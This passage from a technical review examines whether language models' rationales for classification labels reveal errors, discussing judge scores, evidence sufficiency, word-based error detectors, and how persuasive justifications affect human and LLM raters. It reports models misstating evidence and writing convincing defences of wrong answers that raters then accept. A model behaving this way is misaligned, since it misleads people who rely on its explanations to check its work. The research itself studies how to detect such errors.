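Whether a description favours one label over another might be a better sign of a correct classification than whether the description is true. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested several such qualities at once. The researchers gave four models one or five labelled photographs from each of two to four classes, such as flower species or pet breeds, and asked them to name the class of a new photograph and explain their choice. The labelled photographs resemble the neighbours in a bank's prompt, except that the researchers drew them at random instead of searching for similar ones.

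The models explained their choices in four formats: free text, a list of features, if–then rules and statements in formal logic. A separate OpenAI model scored nine qualities of each explanation from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between each score and whether the label was right. Judging by the number of explanations and the size of the reported p-values, they used about 1,150 single predictions per format, not averages. A few of the 36 correlations (nine qualities in four formats) would look significant by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

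Three qualities passed in all four formats:

| Quality | What it measures | Correlation with a right label |
|---|---|---|
| Local discriminativeness | Whether the features named separate the predicted class from the other candidates | 0.30 to 0.35, but 0.21 in formal logic |
| Specificity | Whether the details are precise | About 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Textual groundedness | Whether the explanation mentions everything important in the image | About 0.13 to 0.18 |

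The last score has a confusing name, because it measures completeness. The "hallucination free" score corresponds to groundedness in the usual sense (whether the claims are true of the image), and it did not pass in every format. Logical coherence had the highest correlation of all in free text (0.36) but almost none in formal logic (0.04).

A correlation of 0.3 may sound weak, but it is close to the maximum here. Only 6% to 8% of the labels were wrong in the first three formats. If *p* is the share of right labels and *q* the share of wrong ones, then for a score without ties

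correlation = (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12*pq*).

The correlation would be only about 0.42 to 0.46 even if every right label scored higher than every wrong one (an AUROC of 1). Ties on the five-point scale change this slightly. A correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, similar to that of Llama's stated confidence in the URIEL+ study (0.88). The correlations for the other two qualities in the table correspond to AUROCs of only 0.6 to 0.7.

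Most of the correlation seems to come from differences among predictions that one model made under similar conditions, which is the comparison a bank would need. Some caution is still warranted because the figures pool four models, and differences between models can add to the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate and had the highest average for local discriminativeness (4.18), while LLaMA 4 Scout was the least accurate and had the lowest (3.05). Accuracy and scores were also higher on tasks with more labelled examples and lower on tasks with more classes. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that such differences between models, datasets and tasks contribute less than 0.1 to the correlation.

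The more serious doubt is that the score may largely reflect the judge's own view of the label. The judge had the photograph, and its instructions defined a discriminative explanation as one that names the features that "truly support the predicted class over all others". When the label is wrong, such features may not exist. The judge was also instructed to ignore whether the label was correct, but a model that recognises a Persian cat is unlikely to score long fur and a flat face as features that distinguish a Siamese.

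The researchers' checks fit this reading. They tried a second judge with and without the labelled examples, and its average score for local discriminativeness barely changed. They conclude that a judge's prior knowledge of the classes is sufficient. This supports the reliability of the score, but it also means the judge already knows a lot about the right answer.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the judge name the class itself, then check whether its score for the rationale still predicts errors among the labels it agrees with. If it doesn't, the bank could skip the rationale and ask the second model for a label. The URIEL+ annotators' own answers predicted wrong labels better than their verdicts on the rationales did.

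### Right labels without the evidence

These studies also report the reverse case, a right label with a faulty rationale. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues mention a model that named the right flower but gave the wrong number of petals. In the persuasion study, a model called a first-aid box a gift box but still gave the right label, because its argument was that nothing in the image suggested preparing for a national emergency. Even when the larger models wrote rationales for labels already known to be right, the judge found only 80% to 86% of samples grounded.

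In those cases, the model misreported evidence that was available. *EviDial* investigates correct labels for which there may be no evidence. A model reads an interview transcript and says whether the person has a particular symptom of depression, such as disturbed sleep. The gold label comes from a clinical or self-report questionnaire. The model sees the whole transcript, so this isn't retrieval either, but a transcript that never mentions sleep poses the same problem as a search that returns nothing useful.

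Three LLMs judged whether each transcript contained enough evidence about each symptom. Their rules excluded statements about other people, such as "My mother can't sleep at all," and symptoms from too long ago, such as insomnia in college.

When asked directly, each of the three models gave the right label in 52 of 87 cases, and all three were right in the same 42. The transcript contained sufficient evidence for the label in only eight of those 42. The evidence was partial or absent in 28 and contradicted the label in six. Across all three models and four ways of prompting them, between 69.2% and 96.9% of right labels lacked sufficient evidence. The share was at least 69.2% even when the prompt required the model to quote a decisive statement by the patient.

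*EviDial* assesses the transcripts, not the models' rationales. But if an interview never touches on sleep, a model that correctly answers "no sleep disturbance" can't write a rationale that is both grounded and a good argument for that label. It can only state that it has no evidence or make some up. A clinic that accepted only labels with sufficient evidence would have rejected 34 of the 42 labels that all three models got right.

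That number depends partly on the rules for sufficient evidence. One suitable statement is enough to show that a symptom is present, but the interview has to cover every part of the symptom to show that it is absent. Of the 2,744 person-symptom pairs in the full dataset, 468 had sufficient evidence, and in all 468 the evidence showed that the symptom was present. Every correct "no symptom" label therefore counts as unsupported. Grambank's coders, by contrast, sometimes code a feature as 0 (absent) because a thorough grammar doesn't mention it. Whether an omission can support a negative label depends on the coding rules and on how likely the source would be to mention the feature if it existed.

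Still, the rules don't fully explain the missing evidence, because 76.0% of the pairings whose gold label marks the symptom as present also had insufficient evidence. The source of the interview mattered far more. Evidence was sufficient for 74.1% of the pairings from a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but for only 1.9% of those from a larger set of English interviews about distress. Accepting only labels with grounded rationales would keep many labels from the first set and hardly any from the second, even if the models were equally accurate on both.

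In the same dataset, 468 pairings had sufficient evidence of a symptom, but in 100 of them the questionnaire recorded no symptom. A model that always followed such evidence could quote the patient accurately every time and still get 21% of these labels wrong.

Pairings with sufficient evidence still had a positive gold label more often. The published percentages imply a rate of about 79% for those pairings, compared with 56% for all pairings. Both figures depend on the LLM panel, which supplied fewer than two verdicts per pairing on average, although a check by human annotators supported the finding that evidence was scarce overall. They also depend on the questionnaires, which may reflect things the patient never said in the interview. Some of the 100 conflicts may come from this difference, in which case the model would have interpreted the transcript correctly but been marked wrong.

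## Studies in which the wording of the rationale does reveal errors

A groundedness score measures only what its rubric covers. Researchers can instead collect rationales for labels already known to be right or wrong and train a program to find the words that distinguish the two groups. The largest study of this kind found a clear signal. Four others compared right and wrong labels in different ways, with mixed results. None of the five tested rationales based on labelled neighbours, like those at the invented bank.

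### Word counts from 30,300 rationales

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 63 school mathematics lessons. Trained educators had marked where teachers made one of six "talk moves", such as restating a student's exact words, revoicing them in different words, or pressing for reasoning. The researchers gave GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro the definitions and asked them for labels, with a short explanation only where they identified a talk move. This produced 30,300 labels with rationales. The study therefore covers moves that a model wrongly identified, but not moves that it missed.

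The researchers turned each rationale into a list of word weights. In its basic form, the weight of word *t* in rationale *r* is

(count of *t* in *r*) × log(number of rationales / number of rationales containing *t*),

so a rare word like "verbatim" counts for more than "teacher". They then trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, on 24,190 rationales whose labels they knew to be right or wrong. Each tree asks a series of questions about the word weights. The detector saw neither the teacher's words nor the educators' labels for the 6,110 rationales in the test set, but it judged 81.1% of those labels correctly. Its F1 was 0.830, from a precision of 0.807 (the share of its positive verdicts that were correct) and a recall, or sensitivity, of 0.854.

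These figures imply that about 54% of the test cases were positive. A detector that always answered "positive" would therefore have an F1 of about 0.70, using the formula 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of positives. Compared with that baseline, reading the rationales raises F1 from 0.70 to 0.83 and accuracy from 54% to 81%.

The paper is unclear about whether "positive" means a right label or a wrong one. The table gives the results implied by each reading.

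| Meaning of "positive" | Labels that were right | Wrong labels caught | Right labels flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 54% | 76% | 15% | 5.2 |
| Wrong label | 46% | 85% | 24% | 3.6 |

On either reading, this is a better warning sign than the annotators' flaw flag in the URIEL+ study, which had a likelihood ratio of 2. About 81% of the labels the detector accepted were right, compared with roughly half of all labels.

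### Hedges, causal words and length

Ahtisham and colleagues counted four kinds of words in the rationales with LIWC, a tool that groups words by psychological category. They report that rationales for wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". Causal words such as "because" were more common in rationales for right labels (0.18 per 100 words, against 0.12 for wrong ones). The rates of contrastive words such as "but" and "however" did not clearly differ (1.63 per 100 words for right labels, 1.74 for wrong ones).

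For most of the talk moves, rationales were also longer when the label was wrong. The exception was getting students to relate to one another's ideas, where a good rationale has to describe the teacher and two students. The median rationale for this move was about 22 words long when the label was right, and shorter when it was wrong.

The researchers call causal words the primary predictor of correctness, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the other two differences in wording. The p-value was 0.015, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for four tests (0.0125), and several rationales often describe the same utterance, which makes p-values smaller than they should be. Causal words were also too rare to be much use to a detector. At 20 words per rationale, there would be one causal word per 28 rationales for right labels and one per 42 for wrong ones.

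The random forest may not have been trained on these words, because the researchers first removed English stop words, the common words that text classifiers often ignore. Standard lists of stop words include "because" and "but", and some include "might" and "could". Yet the paper names "because" as a marker for one talk move, so it isn't clear exactly which words they removed. The word counts show that hedging accompanied errors, but not how the detector found those errors.

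Even a hedge can be misleading out of context. In the rationale for one of the paper's examples of a wrong label, the teacher clarifies that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The researchers treat "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it more naturally belongs to the mathematics under discussion. The same clause also contains "because", which is supposedly a sign of a right label.

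### How much does the predicted label explain?

A rationale usually shows which label it supports, and some labels are wrong more often than others. A detector could use this to predict errors without learning anything about the quality of the argument.

Suppose the bank's model labels 500 messages "billing", 80% of them correctly, and 500 "fraud", 28% of them correctly. Overall, 54% of the labels are right, which matches one reading of the classroom study. A detector that accepts every "billing" label and rejects every "fraud" label is correct 76% of the time. It could do this by finding the word "billing" in the rationale, but the bank could get the same result from the labels alone.

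A test in *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that masking the label's name would not prevent this. Their small model writes a rationale, then decides whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The researchers removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales and trained a simple predictor to recover the verdict from the remaining words. It recovered 99.87% of the right verdicts and 97.80% of the wrong ones. The random forest could presumably recognise talk moves from their rationales in a similar way.

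Su and colleagues interpret the lower figure as weaker alignment between rationale and verdict when the model is wrong. A failure to recover the verdict from the rationale would be about 17 times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right, but it would catch only one error in 45. The difference may also be an artefact of unequal training data. The success rate for all cases together (99.82%) is higher than the weighted average of the two groups' rates, which suggests that the researchers trained a separate predictor for each group. Because the model was right 95.3% of the time, the predictor for wrong verdicts would have had about a twentieth as many training examples as the other.

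A baseline that uses only the label would show how much of the classroom result comes from the talk moves' different error rates, but neither the preprint nor the published paper includes one. The published results for individual talk moves suggest that the label mattered. Where the label was that the teacher got students to relate to one another's ideas, the general detector had an F1 of only 0.15, as one would expect if it had learned to give almost all of these rationales the same verdict. A detector trained only on rationales for that move reached 0.46.

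Other detectors trained on a single move scored 0.48 for pressing for reasoning, 0.78 for restating and 0.86 for pressing for accuracy. The last score appears as 0.93 in a figure caption, even in the published version. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often each move's labels were right. If 75% of the cases for pressing for accuracy were positive, a detector that always answered "positive" would also score 0.86.

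The wording may still matter within a single label. Rationales for correct "restating" labels tended to contain "verbatim" or "exactly", while those for wrong ones tended to contain "clarify" or "rephrase". In one wrong case, the LLM wrote that the teacher repeated something while "changing the words", which is revoicing under the definitions. The description may be accurate, but it doesn't meet the definition of restating, much like the Papuan Malay adverbs that an agent counted as auxiliaries.

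### Shared utterances and harder models

Up to four models labelled each utterance, and their rationales probably used similar words. If one of these rationales was in the training set and another in the test set, the detector could do well by recognising the utterance. The preprint by Ahtisham and colleagues describes a random split that would allow this. The published version adds that no transcript contributed to both sets, yet all its results are the same as the preprint's.

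Either the researchers had always split the data this way, or they added the sentence without repeating the analysis. The size of the test set slightly favours the first explanation. It has 6,110 rationales, whereas a random fifth of 30,300 would be 6,060, and keeping whole transcripts together would naturally cause a difference like this.

The detector's F1 was 0.75 on Claude's labels, compared with over 0.85 on those from GPT-5 and o3. The researchers suggest that Claude's rationales for right and wrong labels sound more alike than the other models' do, and warn that detection may get harder as models write more fluently. That explanation is plausible, but Claude may also have had a different share of right labels, which alone would change the F1.

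### Evidence for and against the label

A program can check whether an explanation mentions the words in the text that point towards a label, instead of learning which words accompany errors. Patil (2025) did this in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* for labels and explanations from DeepSeek-R1. The model classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, AG News stories by topic, and short WikiOntology descriptions by type, such as album or company.

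To identify the relevant words, Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. In such a classifier, each word *f* in a text *x* contributes

TFIDF(*f*, *x*) × β(*c*, *f*)

to the score for class *c*, where TFIDF is the word weight described above and β is a number learned in training. Words with positive contributions support the class, and words with negative ones oppose it. Patil took up to five of the strongest words on each side and measured what share of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the results with logistic regression as the classifier.

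| Dataset | Accuracy of the LLM | Supporting words mentioned (right / wrong labels) | Opposing words mentioned (right / wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 96.9% | 51.5% / 30.2% | 12.0% / 21.1% |
| AG News | 84.7% | 53.4% / 47.2% | 15.4% / 24.7% |
| IMDB | 96.5% | 27.7% / 21.2% | 13.0% / 19.8% |

Explanations for right labels mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones than explanations for wrong labels on all three datasets. The pattern was the same with a second kind of classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

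The WikiOntology result is less certain than its large dataset would imply. At 96.9% accuracy, about 2,170 of the 70,000 descriptions should have wrong labels. But the 95% interval for the difference in the share of supporting words runs from 14 to 28 points, which is too wide for a comparison that used all of those errors. Because a share can only vary between 0 and 1, an interval this wide means the comparison used fewer than about 200 of them.

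A more serious problem is that "supporting" means supporting *c*, which, according to the description of the experiment, is the class that the linear classifier predicted. The LLM may have given a different label. Suppose the bank had such a classifier and it correctly chose "fraud" for the customer with the strange charge, while the LLM chose "billing". The word "statement" might then count as opposing evidence, because it points away from "fraud" and towards "billing". The LLM's rationale would score badly for mentioning "statement", even though the word supports the LLM's label.

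If so, a high share of opposing words may only mean that the LLM and the classifier disagree, which the bank could detect just by comparing their labels. Repeating the analysis only on texts where the two agree would show whether the rationales add any information beyond that comparison.

Patil also removed words from AG News stories and had the LLM label the stories again. Compared with removing random words, removing opposing words corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. Removing supporting words corrected 230 and introduced 276, a much smaller net effect. These results show that the words influence the LLM, but they also fit the disagreement explanation. In the tests by Narnoli and Surdeanu, even a vote among neighbours was right on 88% of AG News texts, so a simple classifier may well have been more accurate than DeepSeek-R1. If so, removing the words that oppose the classifier's choice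 would push the LLM towards a better answer.

### Quoting the passage that people marked

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked whether a correct explanation indicates a correct prediction, which is almost the same question as in this reference. They limited explanations to quotations from the document. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw two randomly chosen examples for each possible label, then had to quote their evidence before giving a label.

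The researchers used 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the relevant passages. MultiRC contains reading comprehension questions, SciFact and HealthFC contain scientific and health claims to check, WikiAttack contains comments that may be personal attacks, and Evidence Inference covers comparisons of medical treatments. Recall is the share of the marked text that the model quoted, and precision is the share of the quoted text that people had marked. The table shows the averages for GPT-4. Its last column counts errors where the model quoted little of the marked passage but gave the right label once the researchers supplied that passage.

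| Dataset | Recall (right / wrong labels) | Precision (right / wrong labels) | Errors traced to a missed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 5 of 41 |
| SciFact | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.12 | 5 of 50 |
| WikiAttack | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0 of 77 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 5 of 19 |
| HealthFC | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 40 of 55 |

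The model's quotations were worse when its label was wrong, but it had missed the marked passage in only 55 of the 242 errors, 40 of them in HealthFC. In most errors on MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, the model found the passage but misread it or also quoted other text.

The largest gaps, in precision on SciFact and WikiAttack, are probably due largely to how people marked the documents. In WikiAttack, they marked passages only in comments that were attacks. If a model wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes part of it, its precision is zero because nothing in the comment is marked. SciFact has a similar label for claims that the document doesn't address. In these datasets, the absence of marks largely reveals the gold label, so comparing a quotation with the marks is close to checking the answer.

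The other three datasets give a fairer idea of the link. When GPT-4's label was wrong, the F1 of its quotations fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on MultiRC and from 0.62 to 0.38 on Evidence Inference. It also fell on HealthFC, from 0.37 to 0.29, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some of Gemini's published F1 scores are too high to be consistent with its published precision and recall, but precision and recall were both lower on all three datasets when its label was wrong.

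GPT-4 quoted little of the marked text in 369 cases, including many with right labels, and the omission was often harmless. In 223 of these cases (60%), GPT-4 gave the right label both when the researchers supplied the marked passage and when they removed it from the document. Usually the document contained other evidence that was just as good. This method also requires people to mark passages in every item, and the bank would not have those marks for new messages.

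### An early test of plausibility and entailment

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) directly show the difference between P(correct | good rationale) and P(correct | poor rationale). They trained small language models to give labels with explanations, then had people judge 350 explanations per task on whether each plausibly justified the model's answer. The tasks were picking the more nonsensical of two sentences (ComVE), spotting offensive posts (SBIC), judging entailment (E-SNLI) and answering commonsense questions (ECQA).

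| Task | Right when plausible | Right when not plausible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 96.8% | 78.9% | 17.9 points |
| SBIC | 91.8% | 56.4% | 35.4 points |
| E-SNLI | 93.8% | 88.9% | 4.9 points |
| ECQA | 77.2% | 47.6% | 29.6 points |

Chen and colleagues call a plausible explanation a strong signal of a correct label. If the starting odds come from the model's overall accuracy on each task, an implausible explanation has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favor of a wrong label on ComVE, SBIC and ECQA. That is close to the ratio for the flaw flag in the URIEL+ study. On E-SNLI, the ratio can only be placed between 1 and 1.9, because the plausible and implausible groups in the sample were both more accurate than the model was overall. The large percentage gaps on SBIC and ECQA partly reflect how often the model was wrong on those tasks.

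People can easily answer most of these questions themselves, so they may have judged the answer as much as the explanation. When the right answer was less obvious, a wrong one could look fine. One question asks where Danny was if he missed a flight because he stayed too long in "an object made for humans to relax in". The gold label was "bed", but the model chose "couch" and explained that people relax on couches.

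The researchers also used three entailment models to automate the judgement. For ComVE, where the model picks the nonsensical sentence (such as "I drove my computer to the gas station"), they measured how strongly its explanation ("you can't drive a computer") contradicted the sentence it picked. For SBIC, they measured whether the post implied that it was offensive, or not offensive, for the reason given. On all four tasks, the highest-scoring labels were more accurate than a random selection, and the lowest-scoring ones were less accurate.

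Unlike the entailment scores for groundedness described earlier, these scores also test the predicted answer. That helps them find errors, but it also makes them partly a separate check on the label. This is clearest in E-SNLI, where the task is to judge entailment and the scorers are entailment models, so they could flag a wrong label by solving the task themselves, regardless of the explanation.

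### Why a groundedness score can miss what a detector finds

These results are compatible with the flat grounding scores in the blood-count study, since a true claim can still contain a word that signals an error. In the classroom study, one rationale for a wrong label includes the claim that the teacher asked students to "connect their answer to the previous problem". If the teacher did so, the claim is fully grounded, but the label is still wrong because the talk move requires students to engage with another student's idea. A detector trained on known errors can learn that "connect" predicts an error in rationales for this label, even though it has no concept of the talk move.

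Hedges work similarly. "This might be a billing question" is hardly a false claim, so a judge would probably not lower its groundedness score. But if the bank's model tends to write "might" when it is wrong, a detector can still use the word to find errors. The stock phrase "Insufficient direct evidence" in the URIEL+ study may have been such a signal. The amount of data also matters. The blood-count comparison had eight errors, while the classroom detector was trained on thousands.

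However, such a detector depends on the system that produced its training data. It needs a large set of rationales whose labels are known to be right or wrong, and a new model, prompt or set of labels could change which words accompany errors. A groundedness judge can score a new kind of rationale immediately, even if the score is weak evidence of whether the label is right.

Rationales based on neighbours may also give a detector less information, since many may only restate a vote that the bank can count directly. A detector might learn more from rationales that mention an unfamiliar shop, although those words would also be in the customer's message.

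The bank could test this by training two error detectors, one on the message, the predicted label and the vote, and the other on those plus the rationale. If both raised the same number of false alarms on a later month's messages and the second found no more errors, the rationale's wording would have added nothing the bank could use.

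## What convincing rationales do to human readers and LLM judges

The classroom detector learned which words accompany errors from thousands of rationales whose labels were known to be right or wrong. A bank employee who reads one rationale at a time has no such set of examples, and so may miss information that the rationale contains about its label. Readers may also feel well informed by a rationale that contains no such information, so separate tests are needed to find out how readers use rationales.

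### Whether a reader can catch the error

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the term "error verifiability" for how well a justification helps a reader tell whether an answer is correct. A rater, who can be a person or an LLM, sees a question and a model's answer and decides whether the answer is right. The researchers then collect a verdict from a rater who also sees the justification. The measure is

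v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4,

where each *v* is the share of correct verdicts with the justification. The terms cover wrong answers that the rater accepted without it (v₁), wrong answers that the rater rejected (v₂), right answers that the rater rejected (v₃) and right answers that the rater accepted (v₄).

With equal weights, a rater can't score well by accepting everything. If 90% of the bank's labels were right, an employee who approved all of them would be correct 90% of the time, but v_bal would be (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. Justifications that never changed a verdict would also score (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.5.

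A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justifications helped, because the measure doesn't correct for the verdicts raters make without them. A rater who ignored the justifications, judged every answer afresh and was right 80% of the time in each group would score 0.8. Comparisons between scores are therefore more informative than any one score.

The raters in the main experiments were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could reason briefly before judging an answer without its justification, but had to respond at once when they also saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it produced verdicts closest to those of 19 university students, who judged 40 answers to competition maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

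The students were right in 83.6% of their verdicts without justifications (127 of 152) and 80.9% with them (123 of 152). The drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. When the LLM raters had to respond at once, they were right 55.0% of the time without justifications and 84.8% with them. They did just as well without justifications when they were allowed to reason first (85.0%).

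### Better models, more convincing errors

The researchers then compared seven models on two maths benchmarks and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice tests are closer to classification because the model picks from a fixed set of answers, but they don't involve retrieval. The table gives results for four of the models on MMLU, which covers academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy | v₁ (wrong, accepted at first) | v₂ (wrong, rejected at first) | v₃ (right, rejected at first) | v₄ (right, accepted at first) | v_bal |
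|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.479 | 0.844 | 0.405 | 0.890 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 0.426 | 0.568 | 0.635 | 0.925 | 0.639 |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.073 | 0.198 | 0.899 | 0.988 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.052 | 0.275 | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.563 |

When shown DeepSeek-V3's justifications, the raters accepted nearly every answer. They still rejected only 27.5% of the wrong answers they had rejected on their own. This may be partly because they could no longer reason before responding, but under the same rules they upheld 84.4% of their rejections for OLMo2-7B.

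The questions that a strong model gets wrong are also likely to be harder for the raters, which could explain some of the difference. Grok-4 and Qwen3-8B make a fairer comparison because they were about equally accurate. The raters caught far more of Qwen3-8B's errors, though they also rejected more of its right answers.

The most accurate models usually had low v_bal scores. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90.3% of the time on the harder maths benchmark but had the highest v_bal of the seven models, at 0.833.

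Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training and concluded that verifiability stayed roughly flat while accuracy rose. In their figures, however, v_bal rose somewhat, by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first and last versions of both models on all four benchmarks reported. The gain came from right answers, which the raters confirmed more often. On average across models and benchmarks, the raters were no better at catching wrong answers from the last versions than from the first.

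Training a model to write responses that people prefer seems to have made some errors harder to catch. After this training step, v₁ for Tulu3.1-8B fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers suspect that more fluent text removed cues that had revealed the errors.

### Rewording compared with new information

If fluent writing makes errors harder to spot, plainer writing might help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications in three styles (numbered steps, precise formal prose and a shorter form) without changing the answer. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered v_bal by 0.015 to 0.080 for all three models tested. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small and inconsistent.

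To make uncertain answers sound uncertain, they also ranked responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident *k*% in hedged language, varying *k* from 0 to 100. If confidence had identified the errors, an intermediate *k* should have worked best, because the hedges would have fallen mostly on wrong answers. Instead, the best *k* was usually at one end of the range, and the gain was typically under 0.02.

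This doesn't contradict the classroom study, in which hedges accompanied wrong labels. The models wrote those hedges themselves, and the hedges happened to vary with correctness. Hedges added according to a poor measure of confidence can't do much to help readers spot wrong answers.

Two other methods did help. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternative responses to the same question, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the justification to show the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models on both maths benchmarks. The method did not work reliably on factual questions, presumably because several responses can contain the same false claim. On one set of factual questions, it lowered the score for Tulu3.1-8B by 0.069.

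For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim. The rewriting model then inserted visible notes next to claims that were false or that the checker could not verify. Every model again improved on both benchmarks, with gains of 0.026 to 0.086.

That consistency is better evidence than the size of the gains, because the paper gives three different baseline scores for Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K (0.839, 0.788 and 0.757), a spread about as large as the best improvement.

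Each method adds something the original justification lacked, either a comparison with other attempts or a check by a more knowledgeable model. The bank might be able to get either benefit without a rewritten rationale. It could run its classifier several times and count how often the label changes, or ask the stronger model for its own label.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

A rationale normally argues for the label the model chose, whether or not that label is right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how such arguments affect an answer's plausibility to readers. They took 100 common-sense questions from the Social IQA and CommonsenseQA datasets, with the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

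The arguments raised considerations but added no evidence. For example, one question was where someone without a car could listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and GPT-4o generated arguments both that a bedroom is private and that people often share one.

People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. They also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 LLMs.

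Arguments against an answer had the largest effect. They lowered people's ratings of right answers by 1.39 points on Social IQA and 1.08 on CommonsenseQA, and their ratings of wrong answers by 0.49 and 0.45. Arguments in favour raised people's ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45, but lowered their ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people question whether it is obvious. The LLMs instead rated right answers higher after an argument in favour.

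The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers matters most to someone deciding whether to accept a label. This table is calculated from the published averages.

| Raters and dataset | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social IQA | 1.76 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI models, Social IQA | 1.73 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
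| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | 2.06 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Other models, Social IQA | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | 1.24 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in perceived plausibility between right and wrong answers for every group. When people read only an argument in favour, which is what a rationale usually gives them, the gap shrank by 41% on one dataset and 46% on the other, though right answers still seemed more plausible on average. Adding the opposing argument helped people tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on CommonsenseQA, but not on Social IQA.

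The comparison is weakened by the fact that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier round of annotation. If raters in the new round were less careful, that would also have pulled high and low averages towards the middle. But less careful rating cannot explain why arguments against wrong answers pushed already low ratings lower, or why the LLMs' judgments shifted too.

### Rationales that people prefer

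Unlike these arguments, the rationales tested in *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used retrieved material. A small model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question, and a search fetched related facts from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge. GPT-3.5 then used up to five facts per option to justify the chosen answer and refute the others.

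Crowd workers compared GPT-3.5's rationales with human-written ones for 250 questions and preferred GPT-3.5's about 62% of the time. They rated them more informative and better at refuting the other options, but more repetitive. However, every answer here was right, and the researchers told the workers to treat it as right even if they disagreed. The preference therefore shows that the rationales were plausible, but it doesn't show that they help anyone recognise a right answer. When the small model chose wrongly, the same prompt made GPT-3.5 defend the wrong answer and argue against the right one.

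Mishra and colleagues ran a pilot with 22 staff at an industrial research lab. Each person answered 15 questions and, after each one, saw a small model's answer with a rationale. The model was right 66% of the time for half of the participants and 90% of the time for the other half. Participants in the 66% group reported less confidence in the rationales and rated the system as less reliable.

The researchers conclude that rationalising wrong predictions erodes trust. But both groups read rationales, so the model's errors alone may explain the loss of trust. That loss was also justified, since the model was less accurate. Participants were well placed to notice errors because they had just answered the same common-sense questions themselves.

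Later work suggests that explanations can have the opposite effect when readers don't notice the error. Zhu and colleagues cite *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that explanations can raise people's confidence in wrong answers without adding information. They also cite several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. The students' results and the narrower plausibility gaps fit this later work better than they fit a general loss of trust.

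Mishra and colleagues proposed showing a rationale only when most of GPT-3.5's five answers to the question matched the small model's answer. This withheld the rationale for 58% of the wrong answers on CommonsenseQA and 71% on a set of school science questions. They don't report how many right answers lost their rationales. Readers would still see persuasive rationales for the remaining errors, and might trust them more than before.

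### Judges that miss the flaw

Companies that cannot have people read every rationale may use an LLM judge, but the judge can miss flaws too. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write answers using a specified kind of reasoning, then asked each model in a separate prompt whether its own text fitted that description. They corrected the scores for guessing, and the table converts their averages back to ordinary percentages, assuming a 50% chance rate for a yes-or-no question.

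| What the model had to write | How often it later confirmed the description |
|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% |

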